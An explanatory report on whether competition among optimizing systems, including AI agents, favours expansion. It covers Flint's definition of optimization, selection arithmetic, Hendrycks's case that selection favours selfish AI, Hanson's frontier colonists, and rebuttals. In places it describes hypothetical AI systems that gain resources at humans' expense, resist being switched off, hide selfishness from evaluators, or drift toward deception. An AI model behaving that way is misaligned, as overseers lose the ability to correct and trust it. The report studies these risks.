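# Does competition among optimizing systems produce expansion?

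## What optimizing systems are and what competition adds

An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from many starting states toward a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed this definition in a 2020 essay so that he could discuss trees, building crews and computer programs in the same terms without first settling which of them have minds. Growth and conflict are not part of the definition. According to an argument found mostly in writing on AI risk, however, once many optimizing systems share an environment and need the same resources, those that grow and defend themselves will displace those that do not, until most of what remains is expanding or trying to. Expansion here means an increase in the resources, territory or number of copies held by a system or its lineage (the system together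 with its copies and their copies).

### Targets, basins and robustness

Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from wherever in the valley someone sets it down. The target set is the set of states in which the ball is at the bottom. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system still reaches its target set, here every position in the valley. A ball on the far side of the ridge rolls somewhere else. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, the system can undergo and still reach the target set. The ball still reaches the bottom after a shove, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.

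The target set must be smaller than the basin, which rules out systems that merely stay as they are. For example, a cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. Billiard balls in motion fail for a different reason, which is that if one of them is moved, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

Robustness comes in degrees. If a robot in the valley has the task of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over a barrier across the slope. But the robot also gives the system new weak points, since one flipped bit in its memory might stop it working or make it carry the ball uphill.

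The definition is broad, and not everyone is satisfied with it. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems already had a similar notion, the attractor. *Defining optimization*, a reference page from the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that the field still has no accepted formal definition. Dovetail counts simple attractors as optimizers but considers them dull cases, and it is mainly interested in what it calls agents. So the fact that a ball in a valley never expands is weak evidence about a company or an AI agent. The broad definition does establish that moving reliably toward a target is not by itself a reason to grow, so anyone who expects growth needs a further premise.

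### Staying, defending, growing and copying

A heating system with a thermostat is robust in Flint's sense. It also fits the account of control that Mansell and Huddy (2020) take from control engineering in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, because it holds a variable at a chosen state by acting against whatever disturbs it. If someone opens a window in January, the furnace burns more fuel until the window is shut. After twenty winters, the system has no more resources than it started with.

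A tree is a harder case, because it does grow. Flint imagines a sealed box 100 metres a side, with fertile soil, air and a single tree. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin extends back to a seed in the ground. The tree is very robust. It still grows to full size if someone moves the soil about, strips leaves or saws off a branch, and if they cut it at the base, it may send up a new trunk. But growth only takes the system to its target set and then stops, because the physics of carrying sugars up and down a trunk limits how tall the tree can get.

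Flint also argues that natural selection does not drive this tree's growth from seed to full height, because the box contains no other trees for it to compete with. Natural selection may, however, have brought such a tree into existence.

Some targets have no upper limit. In another of Flint's examples, a person is working to make money, and the target is a high bank balance, which could always be higher. Such a system expands because it steers toward expansion. Under this definition, then, whether a system expands depends on its target.

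Staying in its target set, defending it, growing, and copying itself are four different things a system might do. Patterns in Conway's Game of Life show that a system can do some of these without the others. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules depending on their neighbours, and *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) uses it to make Flint's terms more exact. A "block", four live cells in a square, stays unchanged as long as nothing touches it, but a single stray cell beside it can destroy it. An "eater" can defend its state. When a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, hits it from the right direction, the eater consumes the glider and returns to its original form and size.

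A system that copies itself need not spread without limit either. One commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* sketched a machine that would clear the debris around it and build copies of itself, so that if one copy met something it could not handle and blew up, its neighbours would replace it. Each copy could track its distance from the original and stop copying beyond a set radius. The design is hypothetical and many details are unsolved, but it coherently describes a system that copies itself for robustness and then stops.

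Growing and copying count as expansion, but staying in a target set and defending it do not. Fighting off every intruder does not show that a system tends to take more.

### Two systems in one world

A second optimizing system may have a target that conflicts with the first system's target. For example, a room might have two climate units, one set to 18 degrees and the other to 24. Either unit alone would bring the room to its own setting from any ordinary temperature. With both running, the room cannot be at both settings at once, whatever temperature it starts at.

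The point holds for any two systems, A and B, whose target sets have no state in common. The world cannot settle into both sets, so when both systems are present, no state lies in both basins. If A succeeds from every state, B succeeds from none, so they cannot both be fully robust. Each is a disturbance to the other, in the same sense as an open window or a sawn-off branch, even if neither can detect the other. In Krakovna and Kumar's definitions, the perturbations to a pattern on the grid include other patterns on course to collide with it.

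William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour from control engineering, described the same situation in 1973. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces passages in which he defines conflict as two control systems acting on the same quantity with different reference levels, so that one can correct its error only by causing error in the other. He adds that better control systems produce worse conflict.

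Suppose each climate unit heats or cools in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature and its setting, both units are equally responsive, and no heat is lost through the walls. The room settles at 21 degrees, three degrees from each unit's setting, and one unit heats while the other cools at the same rate for as long as they have power. If both units were ten times as responsive, the room would still settle at 21 degrees, but each unit would heat or cool ten times as fast.

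Real machines have a maximum output, which changes the result. Suppose the heater can deliver three kilowatts and the cooler can remove only two. If both are responsive enough, the cooler hits its limit and the room ends up close to 24, with the heater using two kilowatts just to cancel the cooler. The room ends up there because the heater has one more kilowatt of capacity than the cooler. Without the cooler or any other disturbance, the heater would need almost none of its capacity.

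The case for expansion begins here, because a rival makes spare capacity valuable to a system whose own target never required it. The cooler, however, does not acquire a bigger compressor. Conflict gives an advantage to whichever system has more capacity, but that does not settle whether any system will acquire more.

Wikipedia's editing bots are a real example of conflict between programs, though a smaller one than headlines suggested. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted how often bots reverted one another's edits in thirteen language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human reverted other humans 3 times. The team interpreted this as continuing conflict among programs that nobody had designed to fight. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing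 Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the purpose of these edits and found that the great majority were routine maintenance. For instance, when human editors renamed an article and later changed the name back, bots updated the redirects each time, and the second update was counted as a revert of the first.

A few conflicts were genuine. Mathbot maintained index pages of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form that gave the article's name twice. FrescoBot shortened such links. From April 2010 to October 2012 the two bots undid each other's work 41 times, although their developers had no real disagreement about how the links should look. The conflict ended when somebody raised it on a talk page and a developer fixed the code. Neither bot gained anything from the conflict, and neither had a way to respond to a reverted edit by making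 more edits, covering more pages or copying itself.

Strictly speaking, each bot did reach its target repeatedly. Krakovna and Kumar distinguish *achieving* a state, which means that it occurs at some point, from *fixing* it, which means that it occurs and then lasts. Two systems with incompatible targets can take turns achieving them but cannot both fix them. The argument about basins concerns fixing.

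The two climate units no longer conflict if they are in separate, well-insulated rooms with enough electricity for both. Having the bedroom at 18 degrees and the kitchen at 24 satisfies both target sets, and each unit can be made more robust without hindering the other. If the supply can run only one unit at a time, they compete again, this time for electricity.

Systems with separate goals may still get in each other's way, and how often they do has to be tested. *Summary of the sequence* reports on pairs of artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in simple simulated environments. Agents with unrelated final goals still tended to compete unless the experimenters took steps to align those goals, because positions that helped one agent pursue its goals tended to be bad for the other. Two agents on a small grid have little room to avoid each other,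 so the result is better evidence about crowded environments than about roomy ones.

### From conflict to selection

The argument for expansion is about populations, so it requires selection, which is a change in the make-up of a population because some types last longer or leave more copies than others. Without selection, Mathbot and FrescoBot could have kept reverting each other's edits indefinitely, and Wikipedia would not have gained more bots like Mathbot.

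Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's reasoning to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), some kinds survive or reproduce better than others (differing success), and offspring take after their parents, so an advantage in one generation carries over to the next (heredity). According to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), this is perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. The 1970 version requires success itself to be heritable. A 1985 version, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, instead requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, and it presents the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient.

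None of this is specific to organisms. Lewontin leaves the mechanism of inheritance open, allowing for cultural inheritance as well as genes, and applies the scheme to molecules, cells and whole populations. One of his examples is a test tube that holds strands of RNA, the enzyme that copies them and the raw materials for new strands. With a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. If the materials last, the ordinary strand multiplies about 1,000-fold in 41 minutes at those rates, and the mutant about 1.5 million-fold. The tube fills with mutants although no strand steers toward filling it. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so which strand comes to dominate depends on what is in the tube.

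Lewontin also points out that selection does not need scarcity, a point often missing from the argument for expansion. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the population rises. Selection can thus occur without competition, just as the two bots competed without selection. While broth is plentiful, the slower strain also grows, even as its share falls. Its numbers start to fall when the broth runs short, and the argument for expansion predicts this kind of displacement. The argument therefore needs both Lewontin's three conditions and a limited resource.

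Selection among cells doesn't always lead to unchecked growth, because feedback can limit the cells that divide fastest. Lewontin counts both the healing of a wound and the growth of a tumour as selection among cells. After an injury, certain cells divide faster than usual, and feedback slows them down when the repair is complete. In a tumour that feedback has failed, and the fast-dividing cells crowd out the normal ones.

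### Two questions and four positions

Does competition among optimizing systems favour expansion? If so, does the expansion come from the population, as types that expand replace types that do not, or from what each system steers toward? The answer can differ between the population and the individual system. A tree in a forest may owe its height to its ancestors' competition for light, while the lone tree in Flint's box grows just as tall without any competitors.

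There are four main positions on whether competition produces expansion. One is that selection produces expansion whatever the systems optimize for, because types that fail to grow and defend what they hold become rare. A second is that the result depends on who controls the copying. If people decide which AI systems to copy, the traits those people prefer will spread. A third is that expansion comes from foresight, because a system that can plan will see that resources and power help with almost any goal, and so will gather them. A fourth is that competition can favor restraint and efficient use of resources as readily as growth, depending on the drawbacks of growth in a given environment.

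Philosophers have given the foresight view the most formal treatment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. The foresight and selection views differ most over a system with no rivals. If foresight causes expansion, a capable planner alone in Flint's box would still accumulate resources, whereas selection would produce expansion only in a population, where even systems as simple as strands of RNA could come to expand.

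## The case that selection produces expansion whatever the systems aim at

The selection view assumes very little about the systems themselves, not even that they can plan. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The systems in a population differ in how much they take and how well they hold on to it.
2. New systems resemble, in this respect, the systems they came from.
3. There are not enough resources for every lineage to keep growing.
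4. Systems that take and hold more leave more successors.
5. So systems that take and hold more make up a rising share of the population, even if no member aims at expansion.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are Lewontin's conditions applied to a single trait. Premise 3 adds scarcity, so a lineage whose share falls also shrinks in absolute terms. A system can reach a modest target and stop, and its lineage may still dwindle because its neighbours have used up the resources its successors would have needed.

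The spread of farming, which Assadi discusses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is a possible historical example. Farming yields more food per hectare than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Individual farmers decided to plant crops and fight for fields, but nobody decided that the world should be made up almost entirely of farmers. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen this outcome for humanity if they could have.

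### The arithmetic of shares

A type's growth factor is the number by which its holdings, or its number of copies, multiply in one period. Growth of 3% is a factor of 1.03. The type's share of the population then changes as follows:

new share = old share × (the type's growth factor ÷ the population's average growth factor)

The average weights each type by its current share. The equation just divides the type's new total by the population's new total. A type that grows faster than average gains share, however small its advantage.

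Suppose one type starts at 1% of the population and grows 3% a period, while everything else grows 2%. In the first period the average growth factor is 0.01 × 1.03 + 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0201, so the faster type's share rises only to 0.01 × 1.03 ÷ 1.0201, or about 1.0097%. The average changes every period, but it cancels out of the ratio between the two types, so the ratio is easier to follow. It starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.03 ÷ 1.02, about 1.0098, each period. The two types are equally common after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.03 ÷ 1.02) periods, which is about 471.

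The faster type makes up about 2.6% of the population after 100 periods, 10% after 250, and 99% after 942. If it started at one in a million, ten thousand times rarer than in the example, it would need about 1,416 periods to reach half the population, only roughly three times as long as in the example.

The extra percentage point can come from losing less rather than taking more. Suppose both types add 4% to their holdings each period, but one loses 2% to rivals and accidents and the other loses only 1%. Their net growth is then about 2% and 3%, as before. A lineage that defends its holdings well can therefore come to make up nearly all of a population without taking at a higher rate than its rivals.

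The sum makes several assumptions, and each of them matters.

This calculation assumes no ceiling on growth. In 471 periods the slower type multiplies about 11,000-fold and the faster one about 1.1 million-fold, which few environments could support. If the total cannot grow, the shares follow the same path only if crowding leaves the ratio between the two growth factors unchanged. In a population fixed at 100 units, the faster type would then rise from 1 unit to 50 while the slower one fell from 99 to 50, as the argument predicts. But if crowding holds both types to zero growth, the shares stop changing.

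It also assumes that copying is faithful and that nobody acts against the faster type. If 1% of the faster type's holdings turn into the slower type each period, its growth factor drops to 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197. That is below the slower type's 1.02, so an advantage this small disappears and the faster type never spreads. The result is the same if someone confiscates 1% of its holdings each period.

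Finally, the rates have to stay constant, or at least keep their order, for hundreds of periods. Assadi suspects that in recent history they have not. Technology has changed so quickly that an institution or practice suited to one level of it has rarely had time to become dominant worldwide before the next level arrived. He thinks the pressure could return if technological change slows or stops.

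The equation guarantees that faster-growing types take over, but it doesn't specify which traits make a type grow faster. Premise 4, that taking and holding more is one of those traits, is an empirical claim, and most of the dispute is about it.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used a small population to test whether selection works without its members' cooperation. Twenty agents, all running the same large language model, each answered one long arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each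 token, the small unit of text in which language models write. The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

On average over ten runs, accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, answers shrank from about 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The rules did not reward wrong answers, but shorter answers left less room to work through the problem. In a control where a random draw, rather than bankruptcy, removed two agents each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting the prompts itself favoured careful work.

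The experiment is good evidence that a population can move far in a direction that none of its members aims at. It gives less support to the claim that members who take more will win. In the market that charged for tokens, the most successful agents used the fewest. By the last round, a single founder's lineage made up 93% of the population on average, so that lineage had expanded even though its members used few tokens.

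### AI development as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known version of the argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. That is close to what this report means by expansion.

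He starts from Lewontin's conditions. He argues that AI agents will vary because many developers will build them for many purposes, and because a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than a single one. Heredity, which he calls retention, occurs because developers copy and modify earlier systems, and when they train a new one from scratch they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Systems can also imitate one another. Some systems will succeed more than others because people will adopt and copy them more.

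He counts any resemblance between successive versions as retention. That is enough for selection to occur in principle, but not enough to ensure that a small advantage spreads, as the example with 1% copying errors shows. In an appendix he gives a stricter version that follows Godfrey-Smith. The trait must correlate with how much information an individual leaves behind, partly because the trait affects that amount, and the variation must be able to last without a systematic bias in how new individuals develop.

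Competition between companies then drives the process. Hendrycks imagines a firm that first lets an AI agent draft emails and later gives it a bank account and an open-ended goal such as planning a marketing campaign. Months pass without an error, so managers stop checking. Firms that keep checking have higher costs and fall behind. Some less responsible firms replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their agents tend to do better because they have more options. He describes military competition in a similar way. Leaders may accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they see certain defeat without them.

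As evidence that this is already happening, he compares two chess-playing systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later by playing against itself, was far stronger and more versatile, but its decisions were much harder to explain. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems take more for themselves.

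Hendrycks's argument is about which traits spread among AI systems. A useful system will win users, but so will one that only appears useful. A company is more likely to drop a system that is easy to switch off than one its daily operations depend on. A system that gains resources and influence can do more for its owner, so it gets more use. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), a short version of the argument for *Time* magazine, adds the present-day example of social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the ones that don't.

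Some experimental evidence supports his expectation that competition will favour deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested six language-model agents in 50 competitive scenarios and found that agents able to revise their own strategies drifted toward deception, even where honest strategies would still have worked. But each agent was changing itself, and deceptive agents were not replacing honest ones, so the result shows individual adaptation and is not by itself evidence about selection.

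Altruism is also common in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms usually used to explain it would protect people from AI systems. Animals may help those who will return the favour, but humans will have little to offer far more capable systems. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI system's nearest relatives are other AI systems. Competition between groups can favour loyalty within each group, but it also makes groups harsher toward outsiders, and humans would probably be the outsiders.

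People choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, but he argues that competition largely dictates these choices. On his account, a company picks the system that keeps it in business, even if its managers would prefer a different one without that pressure, so he sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection here. This argument is strong for companies with thin margins and close rivals, but weaker for those that have money to spare or whose customers or regulators insist on safety.

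According to Hendrycks, the effect grows stronger with more competition, more variety among systems and faster adaptation. He stresses that the number of generations matters more than the time elapsed. In the worked example, the faster type needs 471 periods to reach half the population, which is 471 years if a period is a year but about twenty days if it is an hour. But short generations speed this up only if the same trait stays advantageous through all of them, which is uncertain when the technology changes quickly.

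He also adds qualifications that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. A selfish agent does not always seek power for itself, because it may do better by giving resources to its offspring. Selection can also favor smaller bodies, as it does in elephants where there are no predators. He thinks that an AI system obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in writing on AI risk, would fare badly among rivals without such an obsession. He expects a lineage's information to spread, though an individual member might stay small.

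One weakness is his broad definition of "selfish". Under it, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. Any product that sells well by replacing a worker would then count as selfish. This makes the conclusion easier to reach but also weaker, because such a product need not gather resources or resist being switched off.

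Another complaint, made in a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, is that the case is entirely verbal, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a formal model. In it, an AI instance can either use some of its resources to provide a service to humans or put everything into its own replication. If helping makes humans better off in ways that benefit all AI lineages equally, the helpers give up resources without gaining any advantage over their competitors. Selection then favours the instances that only replicate, as Hendrycks would expect.

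The result can change if instances of one lineage share software and infrastructure, so that a single failure can hit many of them at once, and if humans prefer to restore systems that have helped them. A lineage in which some instances help can then grow faster over the long run than one in which none do, because it recovers better from disasters. Lo and Zhao find that this advantage disappears if humans are too poor at telling which systems helped, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. A growing AI population can also leave too little human help per system to make a difference. The model therefore supports the pessimistic argument for AI systems that can manage without people, but leaves it in doubt for systems that still need them.

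### Colonists at a frontier

The argument predates the current worry about AI. The economist Robin Hanson developed a version of it to think about alien civilisations. Some astronomers had supposed that advanced societies would be peaceful and slow to expand, since aggressive ones would destroy themselves first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked which colonists would end up at the front of a long wave of settlement, whatever most colonists valued at the start.

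In his model, colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands, and its colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the wave of colonization has been spreading long enough for selection to shape the frontier. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets the oasis.

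The central quantity is the number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip:

surviving seeds = resources available for launching ÷ (cost of one seed × launches needed for one to arrive)

A colony that waits longer has more resources to launch with, but it loses time. Faster seeds take more resources, and seeds that fly farther are more likely to hit dust or break down. The speed of the frontier is the distance covered per generation divided by the length of a generation.

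Suppose that colonies at the frontier regularly produced two surviving successors each. Some colonies could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little farther, and accept fewer survivors. They would still replace themselves, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This remains possible as long as colonies average more than one surviving successor, so at a stable frontier only one of a colony's seeds survives, on average, to found another colony, even if the colony launches a million.

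The losses make sturdy seeds extremely valuable. If the risk per unit of distance is constant and an ordinary seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the flight, halving that risk raises the chance to one in a million. A million of these sturdier seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the frontier come to care mainly about staying there. They use whatever supports rapid growth and leave behind anything that yields benefits slowly, which might include most of a star's light. The model predicts that colonists spread very fast and leave vast resources unused. Hanson suggests that a wave of such colonists could have passed Earth's neighbourhood long ago without leaving obvious traces.

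Unlike the arithmetic agents, the colonists in Hanson's model plan, and selection acts on their aims. The process can start from almost any mix of aims that is varied enough, but the colonists who remain at the frontier do aim at expansion. The claim that selection produces expansion whatever the systems aim at therefore describes the start of the process better than its end.

How strongly selection favours expansion depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later analysis of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's short hops give evolutionary pressure many generations to act. Settlement by very long hops involves few generations, so competition within the civilisation might lead to different strategies. With the small advantage in the worked example, ten generations would raise the faster type's share of the population from 1% to only about 1.1%.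 An advantage in reaching empty oases first could be much larger, but it would still need some generations to accumulate.

Hanson also leaves out coordination between colonies, as well as later, slower waves of colonists with different preferences. Hanson (2008) restates the argument in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* and gives coordination a bigger place. He says that the mix of personalities among humanity's descendants, from those who strip their surroundings to those who live sustainably, depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

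### A single coordinating power

Assadi counts Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) among the relatively few works that consider at length how competition might determine the future, and cites it for one way this could happen. Digital minds that are easy to copy and modify might evolve to be better at their jobs, perhaps by becoming more committed to work or more afraid of doing it badly. Traits that no longer helped them compete could disappear, as whales' hind legs did. In a later book, Bostrom described an extreme case in which such minds lose conscious experience because it brings no economic advantage.

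The natural remedy is a single power that sets the terms of competition for everyone. Assadi discusses a world government that could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but that hardly anyone wants. In the share equation, such a government would have the same effect as the confiscator of 1%, and it would have to keep acting for as long as someone could gain from breaking the rules.

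He allows for two alternatives. Separate states might coordinate closely enough to get the same result by agreement, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If competition is bound to decide the future when these fail too, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gave each even odds of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, would have to accept at least a one-in-eight chance. Assadi does not defend any particular figure. He argues that ruling out such a future takes a lot of confidence in at least one of the ways of preventing it.

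### Which premises the opponents deny

Hardly anyone denies that systems vary. The objections fall on other steps:

- **That new systems inherit the relevant traits.** This is in doubt for systems that last a long time without copying themselves, since they may have no successors to inherit anything.
- **That taking and holding more leaves more successors, when people control the copying.** Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate breeder scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where they do not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contends that AI is selected for usefulness, which gives it no drive to dominate.
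- **That taking and holding more leaves more successors, as a general rule.** Those who think competition can reward restraint deny this.
- **That the advantage is large.** Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined a civilisation devoted to happy lives beside one of "Locusts" that care only about spreading, and asked how much faster the Locusts would really be.
- **That expansion needs a population at all.** Those who trace expansion to foresight can accept all four premises and still deny this.

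## The case that whoever controls copying decides what is selected

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development so far resembles dog breeding. A breeder decides which dogs reproduce, so a dog that snatches food and bites its owner may leave no puppies, whereas nobody decides which strands of RNA in a test tube leave the most copies.

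Lewontin's conditions hold for dog breeding as well as for evolution in the wild, so they can show that selection will occur among AI systems. But Hendrycks expects selfishness because evolved animals are usually selfish, and nearly all of them evolved without anyone choosing which would breed. Boudry and Friederich conclude that his argument shifts from a broad meaning of "natural selection" to a narrower one. They agree with him that the difference between natural and artificial selection doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it largely determines what selection produces.

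### More and less Darwinian populations

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. A population is closer to the standard case if its members inherit traits reliably, if small changes in a trait usually make small differences to success, and if success depends more on a member's own features than on luck. Empires are a marginal case. They grow at different rates partly because of how they work, but it is hard to say when one empire is the offspring of another. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without variation, so selection has no differences to act on.

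Boudry and Friederich use this scheme to compare AI development with evolution in the wild, starting with copying fidelity. Selection needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect, since occasional errors supply new variants. When an animal or plant cell copies its DNA, it generally gets no more than about one base pair in ten billion wrong. A copied AI model is normally identical to the original, so most variation has to come from deliberate changes by developers. They complain that Hendrycks does not say whether he expects errors or design to be the main source of variation.

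AI systems can also acquire traits from other lineages. A puppy inherits only from its parents, but a company can adopt a rival's published training method within weeks. Boudry and Friederich think that this mixes lineages so much that selection becomes far weaker. That conclusion is less secure because bacteria also pass genes between distant lineages, and they become resistant to antibiotics faster as a result. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might do something similar, by working out what function it needs and finding code that provides it. Copying between lineages therefore seems to remove the advantage of the lineage that had a trait first, even though it can spread the trait very quickly. If every laboratory adopts a method in the same year, the method becomes universal, but no lineage has expanded by displacing the others.

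Another difference is that evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small changes, while engineers who understand some aerodynamics can discard one aircraft design and draw another. A 1% advantage in growth takes hundreds of generations to matter, so it won't matter if developers replace the whole design every few years.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the foresight of the people involved. Developers can direct variation, by changing a system in ways they expect to be useful, and they can direct selection, by choosing which versions to keep. Directing selection matters more, because even if every change were random, the result would depend on what the people choosing wanted.

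### Why fierce competition can favour docility

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have controlled reproduction much more tightly, and in many breeds they have selected for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding. This process has the variation and heredity that Lewontin requires for selection, and it selects against aggression.

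More competition does not have to change who decides what is selected. Suppose two kennels sell puppies to families with small children, and one kennel's dogs bite more often. Both kennels survive if buyers can't easily switch, but if they can, the one whose dogs bite more closes, and its bloodline may end. Competition makes selection stricter on whatever the buyers care about. If they wanted fighting dogs, it would produce more vicious ones. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. AI systems would also be domesticated if an army kept copying the most lethal ones.

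They think people still have this sort of control over AI. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Hendrycks answers that competition dictates such decisions, so it matters little who formally makes them. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but it became one of the safest sources per unit of energy. In both industries, regulators and liability law helped set the terms of competition.

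Boudry and Friederich discuss two respects in which the precedents are less reassuring for AI. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor's cooling system. Developers also don't understand well how AI models work internally. On the second point, Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics, although some of their experiments went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They do not dwell on a further difference, which is who bears the harm. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have every reason to prefer safe airlines. Someone who buys a ruthless AI agent may profit from it while other people are harmed, and in that case the buyer's preferences do not select for safety.

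A capable system might also work out how people were judging it and hide its selfishness to pass. Boudry and Friederich say that this explanation threatens to be circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. Chance variation could supply a first trace of selfishness, so the explanation is not entirely circular. But a Darwinian account would then need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever managing to select against the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They acknowledge that a dangerous motive could still come from something other than selection.

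The engineer Eric Drexler reached similar conclusions independently in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He points out that developers adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors on training tasks. They keep the model designs that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably give useful systems and the data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these choices rewards a system for keeping itself in existence. An animal has to survive long enough to breed before it can pass anything on, so survival comes before everything else it does, but people can copy an AI model even if it sits unused for a year or exists only while it answers a question.

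Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals as a warning. People select AI systems that please them, and a system can please people while damaging their judgement or independence. Recommendation algorithms that maximise attention already do such harm without pursuing any goal of their own. He also notes that language models learn from text written by people who wanted to survive and gain power, so in some contexts the models can act as if they want the same things. He thinks this imitation is easier to correct than a drive that organises everything an animal does.

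He thinks that those who fear AI by default have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable system will become dangerous, while he must show only that some designs will stay under control. That is a fair reply to the claim that danger is unavoidable, but it does not settle what competition will do, since a safe design could still lose to a cheaper or more effective one.

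### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, which people control, from ecosystem scenarios, which nobody controls. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral animals.

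Both scenarios already exist in computing. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and vary them again. This is breeding, because the programmer decides what counts as best. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It is an ecosystem, because nobody sets the programs a goal, though its users keep it sealed off from other computers. Over many generations, parasites appeared, followed by parasites of parasites.

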